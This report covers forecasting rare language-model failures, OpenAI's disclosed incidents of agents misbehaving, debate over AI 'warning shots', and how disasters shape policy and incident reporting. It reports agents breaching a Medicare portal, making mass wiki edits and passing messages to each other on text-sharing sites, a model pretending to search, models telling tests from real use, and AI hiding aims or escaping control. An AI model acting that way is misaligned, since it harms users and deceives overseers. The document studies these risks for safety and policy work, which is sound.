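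*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to extrapolate from test results. A chatbot's answers vary, so a prompt that gets a refusal once may get a harmful answer on another try. The method measures each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if every response in the test was harmless, these probabilities show how close the model came to giving a harmful one.

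The forecast needs a sample of prompts like those that users will send, the elicitation probability of each, and the number of prompts expected in use, n. First, it converts each probability to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the share of prompts scoring above ψ, written S(ψ), often has a simple form among the highest scores:

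ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n prompts should have about the score that one prompt in n exceeds, so they set S equal to 1/n and solve for the score:

ψₙ = −(ln n + b) / a

Converting back gives the forecast probability, p = e^(−e^(−ψₙ)).

For example, suppose one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If the straight line holds, each further tenfold increase in prompts shrinks it by another quarter, to 2.25 and then 1.69. The worst of 100,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour about once in 50 tries (10^−1.69), compared with about once in 1,000 for the worst prompt in the test.

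A model can also be risky without any single bad prompt. The chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour, with one response to each, is:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 prompts that each have a one-in-100,000 chance, this comes to about 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts seeking instructions for dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of test sizes, the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Underestimates give developers false confidence, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

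A later paper, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), also reports reliable forecasts for unseen prompts. But its deployment set was only a little over twice the size of its evaluation set, and the prompts included 25 paraphrases of each question. This is a much easier test than forecasting from thousands of prompts to billions.

### When the extrapolation fails

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method of Jones and colleagues on messages marked as toxic that people had sent to chatbots. They forecast how likely a model would be to begin its response with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. The test messages and the later ones came from the same source, so a change in how people used the models does not explain the error. A straight-line forecast can fail because the highest scores rise faster than the line, or because the test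 happens to miss a rare kind of prompt that is much worse than the others.

No analysis of a model's responses to ordinary prompts can reveal how it will respond to a different kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its worst failures follow the line used to forecast them. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training excludes any change that would improve the forecast by raising a prompt's risk, because a model that always fails would also be easy to predict.

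Changes in use can also make forecasts less reliable, and Jones and colleagues did not test their effect. People who want harmful answers adapt their prompts to each new model, and companies deploy models in new settings. A forecast based on last year's conversations may be of little use in predicting the failures of an agent with access to a bank account.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a distribution they define themselves. Like precursor analysts, they break a rare event into stages and multiply conditional probabilities. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and 20% of that smaller group produce an extreme one, the probability of an extreme response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 500. This takes as few as 200 tests. But the result depends on how they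 generate the prompts, and they warn against reading it as an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI forecast how often unreleased models would misbehave in real use. They had each model write the next response in past ChatGPT conversations and counted how often it misbehaved, then made the same count on real conversations after release. Over three releases, the predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in how often it used a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

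Williams and colleagues also tried a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, this forecast did as well on average as their simulation. Its performance is direct evidence that early failures can predict later ones, at least between similar versions of a product with similar users. The simulation was more useful where rates changed substantially, beating the simpler forecast on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

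### OpenAI's nineteen cases

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June. They include the Medicare breach and other cases involving financial, medical and government data. According to Forlini (2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*), the company published six of them in September, the first under a new disclosure framework. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*) also reported that OpenAI had rated two of the October cases "critical" but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

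The cases prove that agents can do these things outside a test. Whether they predict further failures depends on how common such behaviour is, and OpenAI has not published a run count that could be used with these cases to calculate a rate. AI News reported that an automated monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs by OpenAI's internal coding agents, and the company reviewed billions of agent runs after the attack on Hugging Face. But dividing 19 by either figure would give a meaningless rate, because the 19 cases are not all the misbehaviour that OpenAI found in those runs.

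Agents took over a German wiki about coding, and OpenAI chose not to disclose the incident because it resembled cases the company had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers found that the agents had made more than 15,000 edits. Leaving out repeats may be sensible when the aim is to show what kinds of failure occur, but forecasters need the repeats most of all. Other researchers found agents leaving each other links on a chemistry teacher's wiki and trading more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, according to Fortune (2026).

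Comparisons between companies have the same problem. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 24 incidents from public documents. Of these, 21 come from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that publishes more about its failures will look worse in any such count, so these figures are hardly evidence that Anthropic's agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

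A usable forecast would need the number of incidents per million runs, a definition of an incident that stays the same from month to month, and an estimate of how many incidents the monitor misses. With that data, the cluster in May and June might turn out to have come from a temporary fault in one generation of agents, or from investigators examining those months most closely.

### Would anyone recognise a warning shot?

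Some people see cases like these as warnings of worse failures to come, while others think they are normal for a new technology and that companies will fix the problems as they go.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that organisations give a system important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work. If a robot sent to buy paperclips soon stole them or broke traffic laws, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. They therefore expect a system that takes instructions too literally to fail long before anyone trusts it with something dangerous. They also point out that Waymo, which they credit with a strong safety culture, outlasted the more aggressive self-driving programmes of Uber and Cruise.

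Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this does not always happen. Social media companies faced few consequences for the harms people attribute to their recommendation algorithms, partly because it is hard to show that an algorithm caused them. Correction works best when people can trace the harm to the product. Early tests can also mislead. In one of the essay's own examples, a tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The error was discovered only after the tool was in use on patients, which is later than the argument requires.

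Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of more powerful AI, doubt that warnings will be clear. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will involve a weaker system. People could draw the wrong lesson from such a disaster. For example, if terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies might conclude that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

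They also expect people to get used to the signs. An AI's first attempt to escape its developers' control is a curiosity in a contrived experiment, a slightly better attempt is not news, and a successful one comes too late. Even a clear warning might teach little. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to identify the probable cause and fix it. AI developers, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, mostly retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what produced it. (Whether a warning leads to political action is a separate question, on which they are also pessimistic.)

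The two sides disagree mainly about whether a dangerous tendency would be visible while a system is still weak. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, which developers can detect and correct with the help of other AI systems. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a sufficiently capable system to hide its aims until it no longer needs to. Deception in today's models supports Narayanan and Kapoor, because it shows that the tendency can appear early enough for people to notice it. But people might not notice it in a system that was much better at deceiving them.

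The essayist Gwern Branwen points out that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw from what they observe, such as an agent editing a wiki 15,000 times or getting past a website's defences. Calling such behaviour a warning shot adds a theory about what caused it and what more capable systems will do. Somebody who thinks the agent was badly configured can accept the same facts as somebody who already holds that theory, and see a bug instead of a warning.

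People can reduce this problem by saying in advance what would change their minds. A company might state that it will treat evasion of monitoring as a lasting tendency, not a bug, if its next model does it more often than the last despite being trained not to. Either result would then be evidence about whether the behaviour is likely to last.

### What a quiet record is worth

A lack of visible failures is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed visibly by now. Suppose an assessor initially estimates a 50% chance that a system has a serious fault. If such a fault had an 80% chance of causing a visible failure by now, seeing none lowers the estimate to 17%. If the chance was only 10%, the estimate falls only to 47%.

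Failures can seem rare because nobody is looking in the right place. OpenAI's agents began editing the German wiki in mid-May, months before the public heard about it. Failures can also be rare because the conditions for harm do not exist yet. Deepfake incidents were rare for five years, and nobody could have predicted from those years alone how much they would increase once better tools reached many more people.

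AI models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from traditional tests, and mistook only 5.4% of those from real conversations for tests. Recognising a test does not necessarily change a model's behaviour, but a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence when the model could have known what the testers wanted to see.

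Finding no failures is stronger evidence of safety when people have searched hard and know what their search could have found. Williams and colleagues looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none, using a method meant to detect anything that occurred in at least three responses per 100,000. This is good evidence against common new faults, but not rare ones. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it.

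## How visible failures change policy

Governments often act on a visible failure before anyone has established what caused it or how often such failures happen. They also do nothing about many failures that look just as serious. Political scientists have tried since the 1980s to explain why governments respond to some failures and not others, mostly by studying earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

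### From event to law

John Kingdon introduced the term *focusing event* in 1984 for a crisis or disaster that pushes a problem up the policy agenda. As DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster*, Kingdon described policymaking as three streams: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts and campaigners have already worked out, and politics, including the public mood and who holds power. When the three come together, a *policy window* opens, and people with a proposal ready can push it through.

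An event therefore leads to a law only if officials pay attention to it, enough people agree on what caused it, and a coalition supports a proposal that seems to address that cause. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but seldom lead to new laws, because rival groups use the attention to promote their own accounts of the problem. By contrast, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress over an oil pollution law, which passed the next year.

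Thomas Birkland made Kingdon's idea easier to test by defining a *potential focusing event* as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. It must also affect a particular place or community, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland calls such events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance which will change the agenda. DeLeo and colleagues add that policy windows tend not to open after one-off events and are more likely to open as experience of a problem builds up.

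In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland argues that events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create policies by themselves. The opportunity for change is also brief. Supporters hurry to connect the event to their proposal, while opponents try to delay action until the alarm fades and people notice the proposal's drawbacks.

Without such a shock, policy can stay the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes Baumgartner and Jones's explanation that a *policy monopoly* controls both how people define an issue and which institutions deal with it. Bad publicity can break the monopoly by drawing in outsiders. An agency that already has the necessary powers can skip most of these steps, as California's DMV did when it took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways within a week.

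### How alarm feeds on itself

Public concern about a risk can grow without new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes an *availability cascade*, in which talk about a risk makes examples easier to recall, which makes the risk seem more likely and leads to more talk. It combines an informational cascade, in which people who know little about a risk adopt the apparent beliefs of others, with a reputational cascade, in which people go along with the prevailing view, or keep quiet, to avoid disapproval.

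Joining an informational cascade can be reasonable for each person. If nine neighbours are worried, a tenth may take that as evidence. But if all nine are relying on the same newspaper story, the tenth is counting one piece of evidence nine times.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a dump containing more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. The canal overflowed in 1976 after heavy rain. In 1978 a resident, Lois Gibbs, began organising her neighbours, and the story became national news. A study reporting chromosome damage in 11 of 36 residents reached the front page of the New York Times in 1980. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the study, and they later rejected it. That year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites across the country. By 1994 Congress had allocated $13.6 billion to the work.

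The Environmental Protection Agency had been drafting such a law before the publicity began, but Kuran and Sunstein consider the publicity crucial to its passage. They also say it remains unproven that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone. The evidence is more mixed than that. *Reproductive outcomes among former Love Canal residents, Niagara Falls, New York* describes two early studies in which underweight babies were no more common among residents than in an outside group, but were more common in homes on wet ground, where chemicals might have spread, than in homes on dry ground. Two other studies found more birth defects, but relied on volunteers who reported the defects themselves.

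Kuran and Sunstein accept that cascades can do good by forcing attention to neglected problems. To limit the harmful ones, they propose peer review of the science behind regulations, cost-benefit analysis, a public website with information about risks, and better protecting officials from sudden public demands.

### Events as a signal to act

Scott Alexander argues that people learn too much from dramatic events, but he thinks such events matter a great deal for coordination. His example is the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein. Insiders already knew that abuse was common in Hollywood, so they learned little from the allegations. But people who wanted to act could now see that others were ready to act too, and that a campaign might succeed.

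In a hypothetical legislature of 100 members, 60 privately favour a bill, but each will support it openly only if they expect at least 50 members to do so. If everyone thinks only 30 members support it, the bill fails. If a widely reported death then makes every member think that most of the others are willing to vote for it, the bill passes, even though nobody has changed their estimate of the risk.

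A policy can therefore be justified even if the event that made it possible taught people very little. In simple terms, a measure is worth its cost if:

probability of the harm × size of the harm × share prevented > cost

A preventive measure is worthwhile only if the risk is above a threshold, which is the measure's burden divided by the size of the harm and the share of it the measure would prevent. In Alexander's pandemic example, a laboratory leak raises the forecast risk for the next decade from 21.5% to 27.7%. If the threshold for banning dangerous research is 10%, the ban was already justified before the leak, which only makes it politically possible. If the threshold is 25%, the leak is what justifies the ban. If it is 40%, the ban isn't justified even after the leak, but the leak still makes it politically possible.

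The coordination argument therefore supports only policies that are good for other reasons. Alexander himself blames the shock of September 11 for the belief that Saddam Hussein was planning terrorist attacks, and for the invasion of Iraq. A useful check is whether a proposal's supporters could have used the same figures to defend it the day before the event.

Superfund largely passes that check, since officials were already drafting the law and it applied to waste sites across the country. Two studies of its results differ on its value, though neither's findings depend on what happened at Love Canal. *Superfund Cleanups and Infant Health* (Currie, Greenstone and Moretti, 2011) found that birth defects fell by roughly 20–25% among babies whose mothers lived near sites after a clean-up. *Does Hazardous Waste Matter?* (Greenstone and Gallagher, 2008) found that clean-ups barely raised local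 house prices, which suggests that residents either didn't value them much or didn't know about the health benefits.

### Chatbots and suicide in California

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after forming an intense relationship with a chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot company. California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, entered the state legislature on 30 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, held a press conference with Garcia, and she testified at several hearings, according to his office's *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*.

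Adam Raine, a teenager from California, died in April 2025, and his parents' lawsuit against OpenAI became public in August. Padilla then wrote to every member of the legislature about the case. The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1 on 10 September, the Senate passed it by 33 to 3 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October.

Raine died more than two months after Padilla introduced the bill, so his death cannot have prompted it. It may have helped the bill in its final stages, though the majorities were so large that the bill would probably have passed anyway. Setzer's death is more likely to have influenced the law from the start. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* also lists Utah, New York and Maine among the states that introduced or enacted chatbot bills in 2025. That could mean a law was likely even without these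 deaths, or that legislators in several states were reacting to the same news.

The deaths did not determine what the law would require. *New California law forces chatbots to protect kids' mental health* (Lecher, 2025) reports that SB 243 divided the technology industry and child-safety groups, and that Newsom did not sign another bill that child advocates supported. SB 243 requires companies to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users, including referring them to crisis services, and to remind minors that they are talking to a machine. The law also lets families sue companies that break these rules. Referring suicidal users for help costs little, so it can be worthwhile even if chatbots seldom contribute to suicide.

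On 10 September 2026 Newsom signed a broader law, named after Raine. According to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (2026), it requires time limits for minors, safety plans for chatbots, and alerts to parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law had broad support, including from OpenAI. A photograph in Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Raine's mother at the event, holding a picture of her son. Alerts to parents are more debatable than referrals, because some teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot, or anyone else, if they expect their parents to find out.

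Legislators acted twice before a court had decided whether OpenAI was responsible. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families' cases were still before a San Francisco court in November 2026. Eight state attorneys general had also sued the company on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, note that the complaints share long identical passages and that many of the claims resemble ones that states had recently settled with Meta. A decade of argument about social media had already produced a familiar account of the harm and remedies for it.

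The age of the victims probably mattered too. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a conference panel where Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has a "very low tolerance for harm to children". Another speaker, Simon MacDougall, said that the biggest event is not always the one that leads to regulation.

### Sexualised images and the European ban

The failure behind the EU's ban on "nudification" apps was highly visible but not rare. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted some images of people in swimwear as sexualised and did not examine users' requests,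 so its estimate does not show how many images were made without consent. Even if only one in a hundred were, that would be 30,000 images.

People could also see what had happened without an investigation. Grok had posted many of the images publicly, in reply to requests that anyone could read, so there was little dispute about the cause.

EU legislators already had a bill they could amend. In November 2025 the European Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would delay parts of the AI Act but did not ban such apps. After the Grok scandal, both the European Parliament and the member states' governments added a ban. The amended law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and the ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, has applied since 2 December.

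This is better evidence of an event's influence than the Californian case, because the proposal had no ban before the scandal and gained one within months. The idea of acting against such images wasn't new, however. Pupils in Spain had made fake nude images of classmates in 2023, and a 2024 EU directive already required member states to make sharing such images a crime by June 2027. The scandal seems to have sped up action against a known harm and shifted some of the responsibility from users to the companies that make the tools. Because the harm was so common, legislators did not need to infer much from a single case.

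### Australia after the Medicare breach

Australia's government had considered and dropped a general AI law before an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. In September 2024 it proposed ten compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, such as testing and human oversight. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead. By November 2026, five months after the breach, Information Age was reporting plans for a crackdown on AI.

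The breach clearly led the government to review outdated computer systems, a step that needed no new law. It is too early to judge the breach's effect on legislation. Ministers could start from the abandoned guardrails, but these may not fit the problem. A law written for companies that supply AI products in Australia might not cover an agent that an American company was using internally. Policymakers in a hurry may choose a proposal because it is ready, even if it would not have prevented the failure.

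A new law is also weak evidence that a government has learned anything. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters just give existing institutions more money, without any examination of what went wrong.

### When the reaction does harm

Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, argue that governments, like the public, neglect probability when a risk is frightening. In one of their experiments, participants who had read a vivid description of cancer from arsenic in drinking water would pay about the same to remove the risk even when it was ten times larger.

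After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is much more dangerous per mile. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years and estimated 353 extra deaths. Gigerenzer later estimated about 1,500 extra deaths over a full year. *Driving Fatalities after 9/11* (Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon, 2009) adjusted for trends, weather and road conditions and found 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, and perhaps 2,300 in total.

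For the same three months, the second method gives almost three times as many deaths as the first, because the estimate depends on how many deaths there would have been without the attacks. The cause of the increase is also disputed. *Driving Under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su et al., 2009) found that the increase was concentrated in the Northeast, near the attacks, and attributed it to stress and impaired driving. If this is right, persuading people to fly would have prevented fewer of the deaths.

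Most of this was a reaction by travellers, so it doesn't directly measure the harm done by government policy. An earlier study by Blalock and colleagues isolated the effect of one policy, the screening of checked bags. Airports began screening at different times, which let the researchers compare passenger numbers before and after. They found that screening cut passenger numbers by about 6%, and estimated that the extra driving killed about 129 people in the last three months of 2002. They did not estimate how many attacks the screening prevented.

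Japan closed its nuclear plants after the 2011 Fukushima accident and replaced their output with imported fossil fuels, which raised electricity prices. Prices rose more in regions that had depended more on nuclear power. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that people in those regions used less electricity and that more of them died in very cold weather. It estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28% of Japan's population. *Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) found that government campaigns to save electricity also increased deaths on very hot days.

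These deaths have to be compared with those that the shutdown might have prevented. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) gives an estimate of 130 eventual cancer deaths from Fukushima, and Neidell and colleagues cite 1,232 deaths from the evacuation. Another accident like it might therefore kill about 1,360 people. Japan had about 50 other reactors, so four years without them avoided 200 reactor-years of operation. Even at the highest meltdown rate that Escobar Rangel and Lévêque estimated, 1,954 per million reactor-years, the expected saving would be:

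200 × 0.001954 × 1,360 ≈ 530 deaths

On these figures, the shutdown caused more deaths than it could be expected to prevent. But a comparison based on the last accident can leave out rare accidents that could be far worse, such as a meltdown closer to Tokyo. The government could also have kept the reactors closed and paid for poorer households' heating, since the price of electricity was a separate choice.

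### When reform works and when it comes too late

The law that followed the *Exxon Valdez* spill made oil companies phase in tankers with two hulls, so that a collision or grounding would be less likely to release the cargo. *The Effectiveness of Double Hulls in Reducing Vessel-Accident Oil Spillage* (Yip, Talley and Jin, 2011) compared accidents involving single- and double-hulled vessels and found that a double hull reduced the average size of a spill by 62% for tanker ships and 20% for barges. The *Exxon Valdez* spill provided little evidence of how often tankers would run aground, but the reform did not depend on knowing that. It addressed the way a damaged hull releases oil, which would be the same in most accidents.

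Regulators had a clear warning about the Boeing 737 MAX and reacted too weakly. On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air flight crashed, killing 189 people, after software responding to a faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes an analysis by the Federal Aviation Administration that December. The agency predicted that if nobody fixed the fault, there would be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's roughly 45-year life, or about one every three years. It had reminded pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. On 10 March 2019 the same software contributed to an Ethiopian Airlines crash that killed 157 people.

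In this case, one failure justified a large change in the risk estimate because the plane was new, every copy had the same software, and investigators quickly had evidence of the mechanism. A rule against reacting to single events would have supported the wrong decision.

The harm from over-reaction and the benefits of prevention are both hard to see. Nobody can identify the people who died in Japan because they had turned down the heating, or the seabirds that double hulls saved. The victims of a second crash are on the news, so politicians have more to fear from a visible repeat than from a larger number of deaths that can be detected only in statistics. That pressure favours action after a famous failure, but does very little for problems, such as unfair credit scoring, that produce no memorable event.

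### Whether a warning shot would produce action

Past disasters suggest that the severity of a warning is a poor predictor of the response to it. AI Impacts, a research group, rates some warnings by how much harm they did and how relevant they were to the risk campaigners used them to highlight.

| Event | Harm | Relevance | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | High | Reinforced safety rules that were already getting stricter |
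| Chernobyl, 1986 | Catastrophic locally | High | Two treaties, and a European turn against nuclear power |
| Mad cow disease in humans, 1995 | Significant regionally | Low | Added to opposition to genetically modified crops |
| Cloning of Dolly the sheep, 1997 | None | Low | Added to opposition to genetically modified crops |
| Possible laboratory origin of COVID-19, 2019 | Significant globally | Unclear | No significant change in policy on virus research |

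Mad cow disease came from feeding cattle the remains of other animals and had nothing to do with genetic modification. But it damaged trust in food regulators at a time when campaigners were opposing genetically modified food. An AI disaster could similarly lead to strict rules for a technology that had little to do with it.

International agreements depend on even more conditions than national laws do. After Chernobyl, governments adopted two treaties within five months, one on warning other countries about a nuclear accident and one on helping countries respond to it. Several conditions made this possible. Fallout had crossed borders, scientists could trace it to one reactor, and the Soviet Union already belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had the expertise to draft a treaty. The remedies were also fairly cheap, and the Soviet government had reasons to appear more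 open. The Fukushima accident received the same severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan.

The ozone treaty of 1987 followed a similar pattern. Chemists warned in 1974 that certain gases could destroy the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. When scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a negotiating framework. DuPont, which made the gases, was already developing substitutes, so a deal no longer threatened its business.

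These cases suggest five conditions that favor quick international agreement: an established international body, clear attribution, harm in several countries, governments whose interests align, and a ready remedy. The conditions overlap and come from a handful of famous cases, so they are only a rough guide. They still give little reason to expect quick agreement on AI. No international body combines technical staff and diplomatic standing as the atomic agency does, the leading countries are rivals, and an AI system's part in a disaster may be hard to prove. Although the Medicare breach involved an American company and an Australian government, the response so far has been mainly national.

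To help people who want governments to halt the development of more powerful AI, a warning must also come early enough for a halt to be useful, and it must turn people against developing AI rather than persuade them to buy more of it. Cyberattacks may not turn people against it, since the abilities that help attackers find flaws also help defenders repair them. Military successes almost certainly won't, because a government that sees what AI can do in a war will want better AI than its rivals. Attacks that worsen gradually are also less likely to serve as a warning, because people get used to them.

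Some campaigners for a pause in AI development therefore reject the hope that a limited disaster will bring one about. They find this hope callous and think a disaster probably wouldn't have that effect. Suppose an AI system managing intensive-care equipment caused deaths in dozens of hospitals. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty update, and by the time investigators found the common cause, the public would have formed other explanations and moved on. People can recognise a warning only if they already have some idea of what it would look like and what to do next.

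Others reply that preparing for a policy window differs from hoping for a disaster. If policy does change in bursts, it makes sense to draft laws in advance, build relationships with officials and save some political capital for when they are listening. Much of this work would also be needed to persuade people without a disaster. Smaller failures can help too. Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led American nuclear companies to set up a body that inspected their plants, and after Chernobyl that body became the model for an international one.

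Governments sometimes act before a disaster happens. They signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 before anyone had fought a war over Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty in 1967 before anyone had put a nuclear weapon in orbit.

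## Reporting rules and decisions after a failure

A government can act within days of a failure, but much of the evidence it needs exists only if somebody kept the right records beforehand. News reports rarely include the system's logs, its near misses or the number of times it was used. The company usually has at least some of this information, and reporting rules determine how much of it reaches anyone else.

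### What a reporting system must collect

Companies' incident totals can be added up or compared only if everyone counts the same way. When thirteen cars enter closed lanes, one company might report thirteen events and another might report one. Vague definitions also let companies avoid reporting. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, describe how American carmakers exploited unclear rules about which defect documents they had to hand over. One manufacturer denied that a problem affected safety and later recalled vehicles for that same problem. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts in which the encryption key was stolen too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

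Near misses matter because they are much more common than serious harm. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. A system that collected only the major cases would have had very little to learn from. (The ratio itself is no forecast, since minor and major accidents often have different causes.)

Exposure, meaning how often a system is used, is the most neglected item in reporting rules. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting templates from the European Commission, the OECD and Georgetown's CSET, and found four common elements: the timeline, the systems involved, the causes and the impact. The number of uses is not among them. Without it, regulators could not tell whether a system had more failures because it was more dangerous or because it was used more, even if every report arrived on time.

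The templates also differ in their questions about causes. The Commission's starts with open questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and leaves the root cause for a final report, while the OECD's immediately covers whether the AI was a direct cause or a contributing factor. Starting with a short notice makes sense for AI agents, because the logs and system documentation that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping can take weeks to analyse. OpenAI waited about a month to tell Australia about the Medicare breach because it wanted to finish investigating. A rule requiring a brief first report and a fuller one later would have removed that reason for waiting.

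The people who notice failures need a safe way to report them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Fear of legal consequences keeps many people from reporting failures. In a survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports.

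### Confidential reports and compulsory ones

Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system must make. Two existing systems, one for aviation and one for automated cars, differ on almost all of them.

| Design choice | Aviation Safety Reporting System | Federal crash reports for automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning | Mainly oversight and accountability |
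| Who reports to whom | Pilots and other aviation workers to NASA | Companies to the road-safety regulator, NHTSA |
| Type of incident (safety, security or rights) | Safety | Safety |
| How far the danger developed | Mostly hazards and near misses | Crashes |
| Enforcement | Voluntary | Compulsory |
| Reporter's identity | Confidential | Open |
| Action afterwards | Sharing anonymised lessons | Publication, investigation and possible recall |

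The aviation reporting system works partly because NASA, which runs it, does not regulate airlines. NASA removes names from reports, and the aviation regulator cannot use a report to punish the person who filed it, except in cases such as accidents and crimes. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. Like news reports, though, voluntary reports are better for discovering kinds of failure than for estimating how often they happen, because the number of reports depends on how willing people are to file them.

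Compulsory crash reports provide the numerator for a crash rate. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues) describes a federal requirement to report crashes within one day. NHTSA extended the deadline to five days in 2025. But crash reports would miss cases in which a vehicle enters a construction zone without causing harm. Compulsory reporting may also change behaviour. After states required companies to report data breaches to their attorneys general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful.

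Copying the aviation system does not guarantee the same success. The American railway regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim suspect AI may resemble rail more than aviation. AI companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details, and their employees have almost no unions of the kind that help run some aviation programmes.

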